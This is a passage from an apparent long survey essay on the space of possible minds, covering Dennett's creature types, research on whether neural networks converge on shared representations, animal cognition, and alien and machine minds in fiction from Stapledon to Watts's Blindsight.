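Dennett also compared designs, but he ranked them by a single feature, which is where trial and error takes place. He set out the ranking in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and again in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). The case of a frozen lake, which is not his, shows the differences:

- **Darwinian creatures** have fixed behaviour. Those that walk onto thin ice drown, and those that happen to avoid it leave descendants.
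- **Skinnerian creatures**, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try things and repeat whatever is rewarded. One of them falls through the ice, scrambles out and keeps off the ice in future.
- **Popperian creatures** test actions in an inner model of the world first, so the creature expects to fall through and walks around the lake. The name comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability lets our hypotheses die in our stead.
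- **Gregorian creatures**, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also use tools for thinking that others have made, of which words are the most important. They can read the warning sign.

Testing ideas internally can spare a creature the first mistake that a Skinnerian creature has to survive. Dennett credits mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates with some ability to sort their options before acting, so in his scheme the Gregorian step is what sets humans apart.

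Experiments can sometimes show which step an animal has reached. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it for ten days, then put food at the end. Almost at once, the rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there from the start. A creature that learned only from rewards would have needed many more rewarded runs, so the rats had apparently learned the layout before the food was there.

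Dennett's ranking overlaps with Sloman's layers, since Popperian creatures need something like a deliberative layer. The ranking has no equivalent of Sloman's meta-management layer, and Sloman has no separate layer for borrowed tools, although he discusses culture as a way for designs to change.

The ranking is a ladder, because each kind of creature keeps the abilities of the kinds below it. Evolution may have worked this way, but engineers can skip steps. A 1990s-style chess program has the Popperian ability to test moves in an inner model, and something of the Gregorian ability, since it uses openings that human players worked out. But it lacks the Skinnerian ability to learn from rewards, so it can lose the same game in the same way every day.

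### How far anyone followed Sloman

Sloman told Ball that his thinking on these matters "has largely been ignored". He found this understandable, because real progress would be slow, difficult and too risky for academics whose employers constantly count their citations and grants. Ball disagrees, and reports that several leading AI researchers believe the 1984 chapter had a catalytic effect.

Far more people seem to have taken up the phrase "space of possible minds" than the survey Sloman proposed. Yampolskiy starts his formal treatment of the subject from the 1984 chapter, but Ball writes that the mapping "has still scarcely begun", and explains that the disciplines it needed were too far apart in the 1980s. Sloman kept asking for it. *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* continues what he counts as three decades of urging researchers to study many kinds of minds. *Commentary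 on “An alternative to working on machine consciousness”, by Aaron Sloman* (2009) praises the mapping of design spaces as an original vision of how to do philosophy.

Shanahan has done the most to turn Sloman's phrase into a picture. In the 2016 essay "Conscious exotica" he drew a map with two axes, one for how human-like something is and one for its capacity for consciousness. A brick is at the bottom of both axes, human beings are at the top of both, and most animals lie roughly along the line between them. The exotica of the title would lie well away from that line because they are conscious but very unlike us. Something human-like with no consciousness would lie on the other side of it. The map is much simpler than Sloman's, and Sloman might have objected to the consciousness axis, since he doubted that there was a single thing to measure.

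Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, explains what the axis is supposed to record. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from what people can observe together, mainly bodies and behaviour. On this view, there is no hidden fact about an octopus that the map could get wrong. In 2022 the UK Parliament recognised octopuses as sentient, after a review found strong evidence that they met seven of its eight criteria. Shanahan points out that people changed their minds about octopuses because of what scientists and divers had observed, without anyone having to enter an octopus's mind. On Nagel's view, the observers could all agree and still be mistaken, as his Martians were about us.

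Chatbots are also hard to place on the human-likeness axis. Shanahan describes them as very human-like on the surface and "radically exotic" underneath. They learn by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, while people learn to speak by dealing with one another in a shared world. Shanahan thinks a chatbot is best understood as playing a set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one fixed character. A user can also return to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction, which is impossible with a person. A chatbot would be near the human end of the axis if judged by its conversation, but far from it if judged by how it produces that conversation.

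Ball objects to measuring minds against ours. According to AISB's synopsis, his 2026 lecture, "The Space of Possible Minds", extends the search for minds to plants, bacteria and machines, and warns that a narrower view encourages people to treat AI as human and human thought as a mere algorithm. The axes Ball suggested in *The Book of Minds* (intelligence, experience, memory and purpose) don't mention human beings. But people chose them because they noticed these traits in themselves, so the axes may miss traits that matter a great deal in other minds.

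### What the axes leave out

| Map | What distinguishes one mind from another | Simplest case | A difference it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | Kinds of mental parts, complexity, whether a machine could do it, whether its states fix the next one | A soda machine | Whether the thing is a mind in any ordinary sense |
| Sloman | Abilities, and the architecture behind them | A thermostat | What an experience is like, if that is something further |
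| Braitenberg | How sensors connect to motors, and what lies between | One sensor and one motor | Anything the vehicle's builder has not put in |
| Dennett | Where trial and error happens | A creature with fixed behaviour | Differences between creatures on the same step |
| Shanahan | Likeness to humans, and consciousness | A brick | The many different ways of being unlike a human |

Whether two minds count as similar can depend on the map. A crow that plans and a chess program are both Popperian, so Dennett's ranking puts them close together. Sloman's layers separate them, because the crow also has to fly, feed itself and watch for hawks, which requires a large reactive layer. Doyle's effectiveness question is easy to answer for the program, which a mechanical procedure runs by definition, but nobody has answered it for the crow. On Shanahan's map they are far apart if the crow is conscious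 and the program isn't, and the evidence for that comes from experiments on crows like those of Nieder and colleagues, not from the map.

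## Experiments and comparisons: how alike separately formed minds turn out

The maps from the 1980s have room for an enormous variety of minds, but evolution and engineers might keep arriving at the same few. Marvin Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that they would. He expected people to be able to converse with cooperative aliens because both would think in similar ways, though he admitted that his arguments for this were "very weak".

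He called his two principles economics and sparseness. Economics is the idea that every intelligence has limited space, time and materials, and so needs symbols for objects, causes and goals. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2^50, or about a quadrillion, possible scenes. A creature that remembered only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, and so could not learn from experience. If it picks out a dog as an object, what it learns from one dog can help with the next.

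Sparseness is the idea that some concepts are far simpler than any others that would do the same job. If so, any search that begins with simple concepts will find these first, whoever is searching.

### Minsky's search through small machines

Minsky based the sparseness principle partly on an experiment with Turing machines, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a finite table of rules. Any computer program can be written as such a table. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began listing all the possible tables and looking at what the machines did.

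The first few thousand machines showed only a few kinds of behaviour. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did a simple form of counting, repeatedly adding one symbol to a string. Minsky inferred that a growing mind would almost certainly come across counting, and would find this version long before any other.

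He also argued that arithmetic can't be slightly different. If you try to leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to be 5, so 5 becomes even, and once you have fixed everything else you have only renamed the numbers. If you treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but they don't work for counting things like sheep.

The argument about arithmetic is much better than the experiment, which covered only a few thousand machines. One common notation with two symbols allows 64 machines with one internal state, 20,736 with two and almost 17 million with three. The machines also all shared one notation, and in other notations different things come first. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram studied the 256 simplest rules for updating a row of black and white cells. Several of them draw nested triangles, and one produces a pattern that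 looks random. Nobody knows which notation, if any, resembles the way brains develop. An evolving species also can't start from the simplest idea on the list, because it can only reach ideas accessible from the brain it already has.

Aliens who count will probably agree with us about sums. Minsky only suspected, without experimental evidence, that they would also agree with us about objects, causes and goals. He limited his claim to the earlier stages of mental evolution, when a species still worries about survival and controlling its surroundings, and conceded that we might not understand aliens who had gone far beyond that.

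### Replaying evolution

Minsky thought that accidents in evolution affect only the "fine details", but the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought they affect nearly everything. In *Wonderful Life* (1989) he discussed the Burgess Shale, a bed of Canadian fossils about 508 million years old that contains many strange animals with no living descendants. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better designed than the others. He concluded that if evolution ran again from that time, the results would be quite different and would almost certainly not include humans.

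Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had worked out the anatomy of several of those animals, reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases in which separate lineages evolved similar features, and argued that something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable.

Dennett's distinction between forced moves and "Good Tricks" separates two kinds of similarity. In chess, a forced move is the only one that avoids disaster, and Dennett thought evolution has forced moves too. A Good Trick is useful enough that many lineages find it, but a lineage can survive without it. Camera-like eyes are a Good Trick, since plenty of animals do well without them. If Minsky is right, ordinary arithmetic is a forced move for any creature that needs to keep exact accounts.

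Biologists have replayed evolution on a small scale. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved to grow faster and to have larger cells, as Conway Morris might have predicted. But after about 31,500 generations, only one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. When Lenski's team restarted that population from samples frozen along the way, the ability evolved again only from the later samples, so some earlier mutation must have made it possible. This supports Gould, because the populations diverged even though their shared ancestor and food should have made them as likely to converge as any populations could be.

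The number of cases in a catalogue like Conway Morris's is also weak evidence of how common convergence is, because nobody keeps a matching catalogue of features that evolved only once, such as human language. A feature with a single origin might have been very likely or extremely unlikely to evolve, and we can't tell which from one planet.

### Crows, apes and octopuses

The last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex like a mammal's. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues reported how eight hand-raised ravens did on tests that psychologists had designed for primates. By four months of age, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans at judging quantities, understanding causes, learning from others and communicating. They did worse on spatial tasks.

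There are similarities inside the brain too. Helen Ditz and Andreas Nieder trained crows to match groups of dots by number, and found neurons that each responded most to a particular number. Researchers had already found such neurons in monkeys, whose brains are laid out very differently. A raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, though ravens pack their neurons much more tightly.

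The ravens' results are good evidence that a layered cortex isn't necessary for these abilities, but weaker evidence that unrelated minds converge. The common ancestor of ravens and apes already had a brain, with neurons that worked much as ours do, and could presumably learn from reward. The tests also came from research on primates, so they could show where ravens resemble apes but would probably miss anything ravens do that apes don't.

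Octopuses are a harder test, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal with a simple nervous system that lived well over 500 million years ago. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a single lens that focuses an image on a retina. The light-sensitive cells in the octopus retina point towards the light, while those in vertebrates point away from it, so octopuses have no blind spot. In the part of the octopus brain that stores memories, connections between neurons strengthen with use, as they do in our hippocampus, but without the receptor that mammals usually rely on for this.

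A 2021 study tested the patience of six cuttlefish by letting them take a piece of prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. Some waited up to 130 seconds, about as long as chimpanzees and crows wait in similar tests. The most patient cuttlefish were also the quickest learners, a link that researchers had already found in chimpanzees.

The octopus nervous system is organised in a much less familiar way. About two thirds of its roughly 500 million neurons are in the arms. When researchers cut an arm's connection to the brain and then stimulated the arm, it still unrolled as it does in a normal reach, so the brain apparently doesn't have to work out every bend.

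Even here, the two lineages had a common inheritance. Both build their light-sensitive cells around proteins of the same ancient family, and the same gene, *Pax6*, helps to start the growth of eyes in both. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that similar solutions need not mean there is one best solution. They think species come to represent the world alike only where they face the same demands. Mantis shrimps, for instance, have sixteen types of light-sensitive cell, while our three types of colour receptor suit what our ancestors needed to see and don't make our sight better or worse.

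### How researchers compare neural networks

An artificial neural network is a program with very many adjustable values, which are set during training by trial and correction. Two networks need not share an ancestor, and as Yudkowsky claimed, their designs could in principle differ more than a person and a petunia do. Networks therefore seem ideal for testing whether separately formed systems turn out alike.

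A network converts each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. The numbers from two networks don't correspond, but researchers can compare which items each network places close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are different shadows of the same world.

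Their main measure uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, for example, the researchers find the ten pictures that the vision model places nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. If two of those ten captions belong to pictures among the first ten, the lighthouse scores 0.2. The overall score is the average over all the items, and it would be about 0.01 if the models had nothing in common.

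Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while the weak ones varied more. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely. But the similarity score between language and vision models reached only 0.16, meaning that a pair shared fewer than two out of ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

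"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gave three reasons to expect the representations in different neural networks to converge. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The last reason is close to Minsky's sparseness principle.

They also proved that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two things tend to occur together. These end up measuring the similarity of things a and b, apart from a constant, by

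similarity(a, b) = log [P(a given b) / P(a)]

Here P(a) is how often a occurs, and P(a given b) is how often a occurs when b occurs around the same time. If umbrellas are present 2% of the time, but 20% of the time when it is raining, the similarity of umbrellas and rain is log 10, or about 2.3. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from words would both arrive at 2.3 if every event had exactly one picture and one description. But a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues point out that no picture could easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

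### Whether the agreement is real

Large models can appear more alike than they are because of how similarity is measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some measures give higher scores to longer lists of numbers even when the lists are random. Researchers also usually report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other, so comparing two networks with 30 layers each gives 900 chances of a lucky match.

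Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items so that pictures no longer went with their own captions, and recalculating the score 200 times. If s is the real score, and t is a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores fall below, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125. They applied this to centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares all the similarities in the whole set. Before the correction, the correlation between CKA and the ability of the language model was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For the measure that counts shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, and found little evidence that the overall arrangement converges.

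In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) accept the correction but interpret it differently. They linked all the items in each representation into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. The trees of better models were more alike in which items they linked, even across the whole set, but this trend faded when the links also had to match in length. On this account, the models' representations share the same neighbours but differ in the distances between them.

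Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the older measure. They also argue that correcting for picking the best of many layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

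Measured similarity also depends on the size of the comparison set. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the shared-neighbour score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small set, both models may place the same two cars closest together because there are hardly any other cars. With millions of items, the vision model's nearest match is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car.

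Finding the same ten nearest neighbours among 15 million items is a much finer test than finding them among 1,024, and Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in the score to this. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the score stayed steady. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept much of their agreement on the finer test. Longer captions helped only partly, with the gains stopping at between 100 and 250 words. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model have overlapping Umwelten, in Uexküll's sense.

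Image and language models seem to sort the world into the same broad categories, but they arrange things differently within each category. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence for convergence in calling it "already overwhelming", though it also grants that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

### Shared data and shared tasks

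Even real agreement between models might come from shared training data. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, and *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable at this scale. Its comparison with untrained networks showed almost no similarity, however, so design alone does not explain the agreement.

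Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, tested separately whether sharing data and sharing tasks make networks more alike. To vary the tasks while keeping the data the same, they made images that each combined a coloured shape with a digit, and trained pairs of networks on exactly the same images. In some pairs, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, while in others both learned to name everything. The networks became more alike as their tasks overlapped more. Sharing data also generally made networks more alike, and the link was strongest when both data and tasks overlapped. The networks were small and each pair had the same design, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models.

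Scientific models allow a fairer test of whether the world itself makes separately trained systems alike, because they learn about matter from very different descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 of them. Some were given molecules as strings of letters and others as positions of atoms in space, but the two kinds still formed representations that were similar to a significant degree. Models that were better at predicting a material's energy also had representations closer to those of the best model.

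But when given structures very unlike their training data, nearly all the models fell back on similar representations that carried little information, so they agreed because they were missing the same things. Two systems can therefore agree without both being right. The models' family tree also followed their training data more closely than their design.

Vision models that cope well with new images also tend to resemble one another and to match human brain scans more closely, according to *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026). Bosch and colleagues explain this by the similar demands that the networks and our brains face, since people took the photographs, chose the categories and designed the networks. They suggest training networks on smells or echoes, or on the surroundings of other species, to see whether those networks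 form separate clusters. They predict that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not represent the world as we do. Huh and colleagues had also allowed that the wish to build human-like systems might explain some of the convergence.

### Different pressures

Systems can also represent the world in similar ways but have different goals. Two chess players may see the same threats on the board while each tries to beat the other. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in *The space of minds* that animals and language models differ most in the pressures that formed them.

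Karpathy writes that animals have bodies to keep alive in a dangerous world. Natural selection gave them fear, anger and a drive for status, and social life made them attentive to friends and enemies. Language models first learn to imitate human text. Developers then reward them for solving problems and test versions on large numbers of users to see which keeps people coming back. He thinks this leaves a model inclined to guess what will earn a reward and to seek the average user's approval. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but a muddled one, because they learned from human writing.

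The note is a short opinion piece with no measurements, though Li and colleagues' finding that tasks shape representations fits its main premise. Karpathy overstates his case when he says that animals are under more pressure to be good at everything because failing at any task means death. Moths, for example, have circled lamps for centuries without dying out. Selection acts against failures that are common and harmful, and commercial testing probably does much the same.

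His description of animal intelligence as "a single point" or a little cloud also holds only for some ways of comparing minds. An octopus and a chimpanzee, for example, are far apart if minds are compared by where their neurons are.

### Different materials

Octopuses and apes are made of the same kind of material, but the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that minds made of quite different material could be conscious too, as UC Riverside's *Consciousness likely not unique to earthlings, paper says* (2026) reports. They call a property "substrate flexible" if different materials can produce it. Holding water is one example, since a cup can be glass or plastic.

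They argue from probabilities rather than from a definition of consciousness. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, and they assume that it has contained at least 1,000 civilisations with sophisticated behaviour. They think it would be surprising if all of these had evolved from the same biochemical building blocks. Following Copernicus, they add that we should not assume our own position is special, and it would be strange luck if only the civilisations built like us were conscious.

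If each of 1,000 civilisations independently had a 99% chance of sharing our chemistry, the chance that all of them did would be 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But if only water and our kind of proteins could support complex life, every civilisation would share our chemistry, however many there were. Schwitzgebel and Pober can point out that astrobiologists have proposed other amino acids and solvents, though nobody has yet found anything alive that uses them.

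The appeal to Copernicus is also open to question. Only a conscious being can wonder whether it is special, so we were bound to find ourselves among the conscious species, however few there are. Someone who ties consciousness to our chemistry could say that this explains our position without luck, but would still have to explain why our chemistry matters when creatures made of something else could build cities and discuss philosophy.

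Schwitzgebel and Pober disagree with each other about AI, and their argument doesn't settle the question, because minds might be possible in many materials but not all, just as cups can be made of many materials but not of smoke.

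## Cases from fiction: alien and machine minds from Stapledon to Blindsight

A novelist can write about a cloud of gas with a mind without having to argue, as a philosopher would, that such a mind is possible. John W. Campbell, who became editor of the magazine *Astounding* in 1937, challenged writers to create a being that thinks at least as well as a man "but not like a man", according to Reactor's *Embracing the Impossible Puzzle of Stanislaw Lem’s Solaris*. This is difficult because readers have to follow the story, and the easier a creature's thoughts are to follow, the more they probably resemble the reader's own.

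Readers can treat a novel of this type as a thought experiment, in which the author changes something about a mind and works out what follows. It can reveal that two traits people assume go together might be separable. But it can't show that the mind it describes could exist, because a story only has to seem consistent, while a real mind needs energy, working parts and some way of coming into being. Of Dennett's four grades of possibility, a story can establish at most the weakest, and perhaps not even that, since readers enjoy time-travel stories that contradict themselves.

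### Different bodies

The British philosopher Olaf Stapledon invented more kinds of mind than almost anyone else. In *Star Maker* (1937), he set out to regard human affairs "with as little human prejudice as possible", and he admitted in the preface that the book was "no novel at all". The narrator leaves his body while sitting on a hill near his suburban home and travels among the stars. On other planets he enters the inhabitants' minds and shares their experiences. Nagel thought nobody could do this with a bat, and Stapledon avoids this problem by giving his narrator telepathy.

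The first aliens he meets, the Other Men, see poorly but have a fine sense of taste. They taste with their hands and feet as well as their mouths, so they know metal, wood and one another by flavour. Their races despise each other for their flavour, and they have fought religious wars over whether God is mainly sweet or mainly salty.

The satire works because almost everything else about the Other Men is human, including their factories, their nationalism and their addiction to radio. The bookseller Nextory describes the alien life in *Star Maker* as a commentary on human politics between the wars, which fits the Other Men well. They show clearly how arbitrary it is to rank people by skin colour. But Stapledon says little about how relying on taste might change thinking. Flavours mix and linger, so a creature that depended on them might not divide the world into separate objects as readily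 as we do, though Minsky expected every intelligence to use the idea of an object.

Stapledon's earlier book, *Last and First Men* (1930), follows eighteen successive human species over two billion years. The third species creates the fourth, the Great Brains, by growing human brains so large that each one fills a building. The Great Brains are enormously curious and have very few other motives. They make great progress in science but none on questions about what is worth caring about. They conclude that answering these questions requires bodies and feelings, which they lack, so they design a fifth species that has both. SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* lists six of the later species as higher orders of wisdom, but not the Great Brains.

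Aquinas ranked intellects without bodies above human ones, and Stapledon's story reverses this ranking. The Great Brains fail only because he wrote it that way, so the story doesn't prove that a pure intellect would get stuck. But Stapledon does question the common assumption that a mind that becomes intelligent enough will eventually understand everything else too.

### Several bodies, one mind

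Stapledon also varied how many bodies a mind has. His Martians are clouds of microscopic particles that communicate by radiation. The clouds can act separately or merge into a single mind. In *Star Maker*, flocks of small birds share one mind by radio, and the narrator and the travellers who join him gradually merge too. Risingshadow's *Star Maker* describes them as a community that is both "I" and "We". Stapledon is much better at saying that these group minds are wise than at showing their daily lives.

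Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, worked out the practical details in *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). His Tines look somewhat like dogs with long necks. One alone is barely smarter than an animal, but four to eight together make a person, because they constantly exchange thoughts as high-pitched sound. Several consequences follow:

- If two packs come close together, their thoughts interfere and both become confused. Packs therefore keep their distance, and they are astonished that humans can work side by side and still think.
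- If one member of a pack dies, the person survives but changes, and may choose a replacement for the skills it would bring.
- A pack that keeps replacing its members can outlive all of them. One ruler has preserved her personality for centuries by careful breeding.
- Members of two packs can combine into a new person with some of the memories of each. One such person is part schoolteacher and part tyrant.

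Rough arithmetic suggests that the speed of sound would not prevent a pack from sharing one mind. Sound crosses three metres of air in about 9 thousandths of a second, roughly the time a signal takes to pass between the two halves of a human brain. The amount of information sound can carry is a bigger problem. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, so if each carried only one bit per second, the total would be 200 million bits per second. Ultrasound with a bandwidth of 300,000 hertz might carry 3 million. The members of a pack would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately and share only the results. That might be enough to make one person, but nobody knows how much communication a single mind requires.

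The Tines are probably the most useful invented minds for thinking about what a person is. People take it for granted that each mind has one body and ends when that body dies, but Vinge shows that this depends on how the parts of a mind are connected. His packs resemble the bird with two conscious subjects that Birch and colleagues considered, except that several bodies share one mind instead of two minds sharing one body. Vinge changed how the Tines' minds are put together but left most of their motives alone, so a pack's ambitions, jokes and grief are thoroughly human, and he can describe the Tines from the inside.

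### Minds as large as a solar system

In *The Black Cloud* (1957), the British astronomer Fred Hoyle imagined a cloud of gas about as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. It settles around the Sun and blocks its light, causing disasters on Earth. Scientists notice that the upper atmosphere changes in response to their radio transmissions, and again whenever they change the wavelength. They conclude that something in the cloud is reacting to them. They send it information about human language and science, and it learns to talk to them.

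The Cloud is surprised to find intelligence on a planet, because gravity limits how large an animal's brain can grow and creatures on a planet's surface get very little of their star's energy. The Cloud has neither problem, and can add to its own brain whenever it wants. Hoyle's scientists also discuss whether it might contain many individuals. Kingsley, the astronomer who leads them, argues that people are separate individuals largely because speech carries so little information. Radio carries much more, so beings that exchanged all their thoughts by radio would in effect be one individual. The Tines work on the same principle, but use sound.

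Light would take more than eight minutes to cross the Cloud, while a signal crosses a human brain in about a hundredth of a second. If the Cloud used its full width to think, each thought would be extremely slow, so it could hold a conversation only by thinking in a much smaller region. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, yet *Star Maker* culminates in minds that span galaxies. Stapledon relied on instant telepathy, which no known physical process could provide.

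Stapledon's stars are also conscious. They move in a kind of dance, and a star on its proper path moves exactly as the law of gravity predicts. Even an astronomer who predicted every star's motion perfectly would therefore have no evidence that stars lack minds. Accurately predicting what something does from physics isn't enough to rule out a mind, and the same is true of a person whose brain follows the laws of physics. But this gives us no reason to believe that stars have minds, since accurate prediction wouldn't rule out a mind in a brick either. In the story, the evidence comes only when engineers try to push stars off their paths, and the stars erupt and burn their planets.

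Hoyle's novel also shows how an author's opinions can end up in a mind that is supposed to be far more intelligent than any human. Hoyle rejected the Big Bang theory and believed that the universe had always existed. When the scientists in the novel ask about the first of its kind, the Cloud doubts that there ever was one, and they take this as evidence against the Big Bang. In 1965 astronomers reported radiation left over from the early universe, and most of the field abandoned Hoyle's view.

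Near the end of Fred Hoyle's *The Black Cloud*, Kingsley and a colleague try to learn the Cloud's way of thinking directly, through patterns of flashing light, and both die. A doctor suspects that the new ideas conflicted with what they already believed, and that the gardener might have survived because he had fewer ideas to overturn. Their deaths also let Hoyle avoid describing the Cloud's deepest thoughts, since nobody survives to report them.

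### Intelligence without consciousness

The minds that Stapledon, Hoyle and Vinge invented all have experiences, but the aliens in Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) are highly intelligent and have none. Watts, a Canadian novelist who trained as a marine biologist, explains in his notes that he was tired of aliens who were just humans with bumpy foreheads, and wanted one that was truly strange but still biologically plausible. The title refers to the condition in which people respond to objects they report not seeing.

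In *Blindsight*, a ship from Earth meets a growing, city-sized object called *Rorschach* far beyond Neptune. It talks to the crew in fluent English that it picked up from human transmissions. The ship's linguist concludes that it doesn't understand what it is saying, like the man with the rule book in Searle's Chinese room. But the narrator, Siri Keeton, has already given the standard reply to Searle, that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man inside it doesn't. So the aliens' fluent English is no evidence either way about whether they understand it.

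The scramblers live inside *Rorschach*. They are many-armed animals with no genes and nothing the crew's biologist recognises as a brain. The crew capture two and keep them in separate pens. The linguist shows one of them a shape, gives the other a menu of shapes, and exposes them to painful microwaves until the second picks the right one. The second can succeed only if the first has told it the answer, so the crew know the scramblers are communicating even though nobody can decode their language. The scramblers begin with yellow squares, and less than seven minutes later they can tell apart two moving 26-sided solids that differ by one face in a single frame. They soon predict ten-digit prime numbers on demand.

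The evidence that the scramblers aren't conscious is much weaker. When the linguist asks one of them to name the objects on its screen, it lists a polyhedron, a star and *Rorschach*, but leaves out the picture of a scrambler. Keeton later decides that it named the things it was aware of, and that it isn't aware of itself. But the linguist had first attributed the omission to the animal's dying condition, and conscious people also sometimes forget to include themselves when they count the guests at a table.

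Watts then imagines how such a creature would interpret human speech. It can decode our broadcasts, but remarks about enjoying someone's company or appreciating a piece of music contain nothing it can use. Because the broadcasts are too well organised to be accidental, the creature concludes that somebody has disguised nonsense as information to make others waste effort on it, much as a virus exploits a cell. It therefore treats them as an attack, and telling it "we come in peace" would only make things worse.

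This idea is ingenious, but it conflicts with Watts's notes, where he writes that a creature can track what others intend without being self-aware. A scrambler with that ability could treat "I really enjoyed him" as evidence that the speaker will probably visit the same person again. *Rorschach* also carries on convincing conversations, so it must have found some pattern in how people use such phrases.

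Watts gives several reasons for taking the premise seriously:

1. Most of what the brain does is unconscious, and in everyday life consciousness may do little more than receive reports and take credit for decisions.
2. Consciousness is slow and uses energy, and attention to one's own feelings can distract from danger.
3. Chimpanzees have larger brains for their size than orangutans but recognise themselves in mirrors less reliably, so self-awareness may be a phase that some lineages grow out of.
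4. In a 2006 study led by the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, people made better complex choices when something distracted them than when they thought the choice over.

Later evidence has weakened the fourth reason. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this type of experiment with 399 people and found that distraction gave no advantage. The third reason depends on treating success with a mirror as a measure of consciousness, but an animal can fail to recognise itself and still feel pain. Watts is usually careful to separate intelligence from consciousness, but here he treats consciousness and self-awareness as the same. Birch and colleagues treat selfhood as one of five dimensions of conscious experience.

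The first reason is much better supported, and blindsight is a real example of it. But people with the condition usually respond less accurately than people with normal sight, and many respond only when an experimenter asks them to guess. This suggests that awareness might help, but doesn't prove it, because the brain damage that removed their awareness also removed much of their visual information. It is equally hard to assess how much energy consciousness uses. Watts cites an experiment in which fruit flies bred for learning did worse when competing for food, but concedes that this concerns intelligence rather than consciousness. Nobody has measured the energy consciousness uses separately from the brain processes that go with it. If consciousness is simply what certain processes are like from the inside, it would use no additional energy.

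A character in *Blindsight* objects that natural selection would have eliminated consciousness if it were so harmful. The ship's commander replies that selection keeps whatever beats the available alternatives, and that humans are like flightless birds on an island that no predator has reached. Watts adds in his notes that a dodo could have cited its own survival as proof of its superiority. This reply is good if only humans are conscious, but much weaker if mammals, birds and octopuses are too, because together these animals have faced every kind of competitor on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

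The scramblers also differ from the unconscious duplicates of people that Dennett considered impossible. Those would work exactly as people do, whereas Watts says the scramblers have no circuits that monitor their thinking. Dennett could therefore accept that they are unconscious but question whether they could be so clever. One scrambler hides from the crew by moving only while their eyes jump from one point to another, and the biologist believes it invented this trick on the spot. A creature that invents strategies and drops the ones that fail must keep some track of how its own plans are going, which is a function of what Sloman called meta-management. Watts could reply that this can happen without any experience, but the strength of that reply depends on the theory of consciousness behind it.

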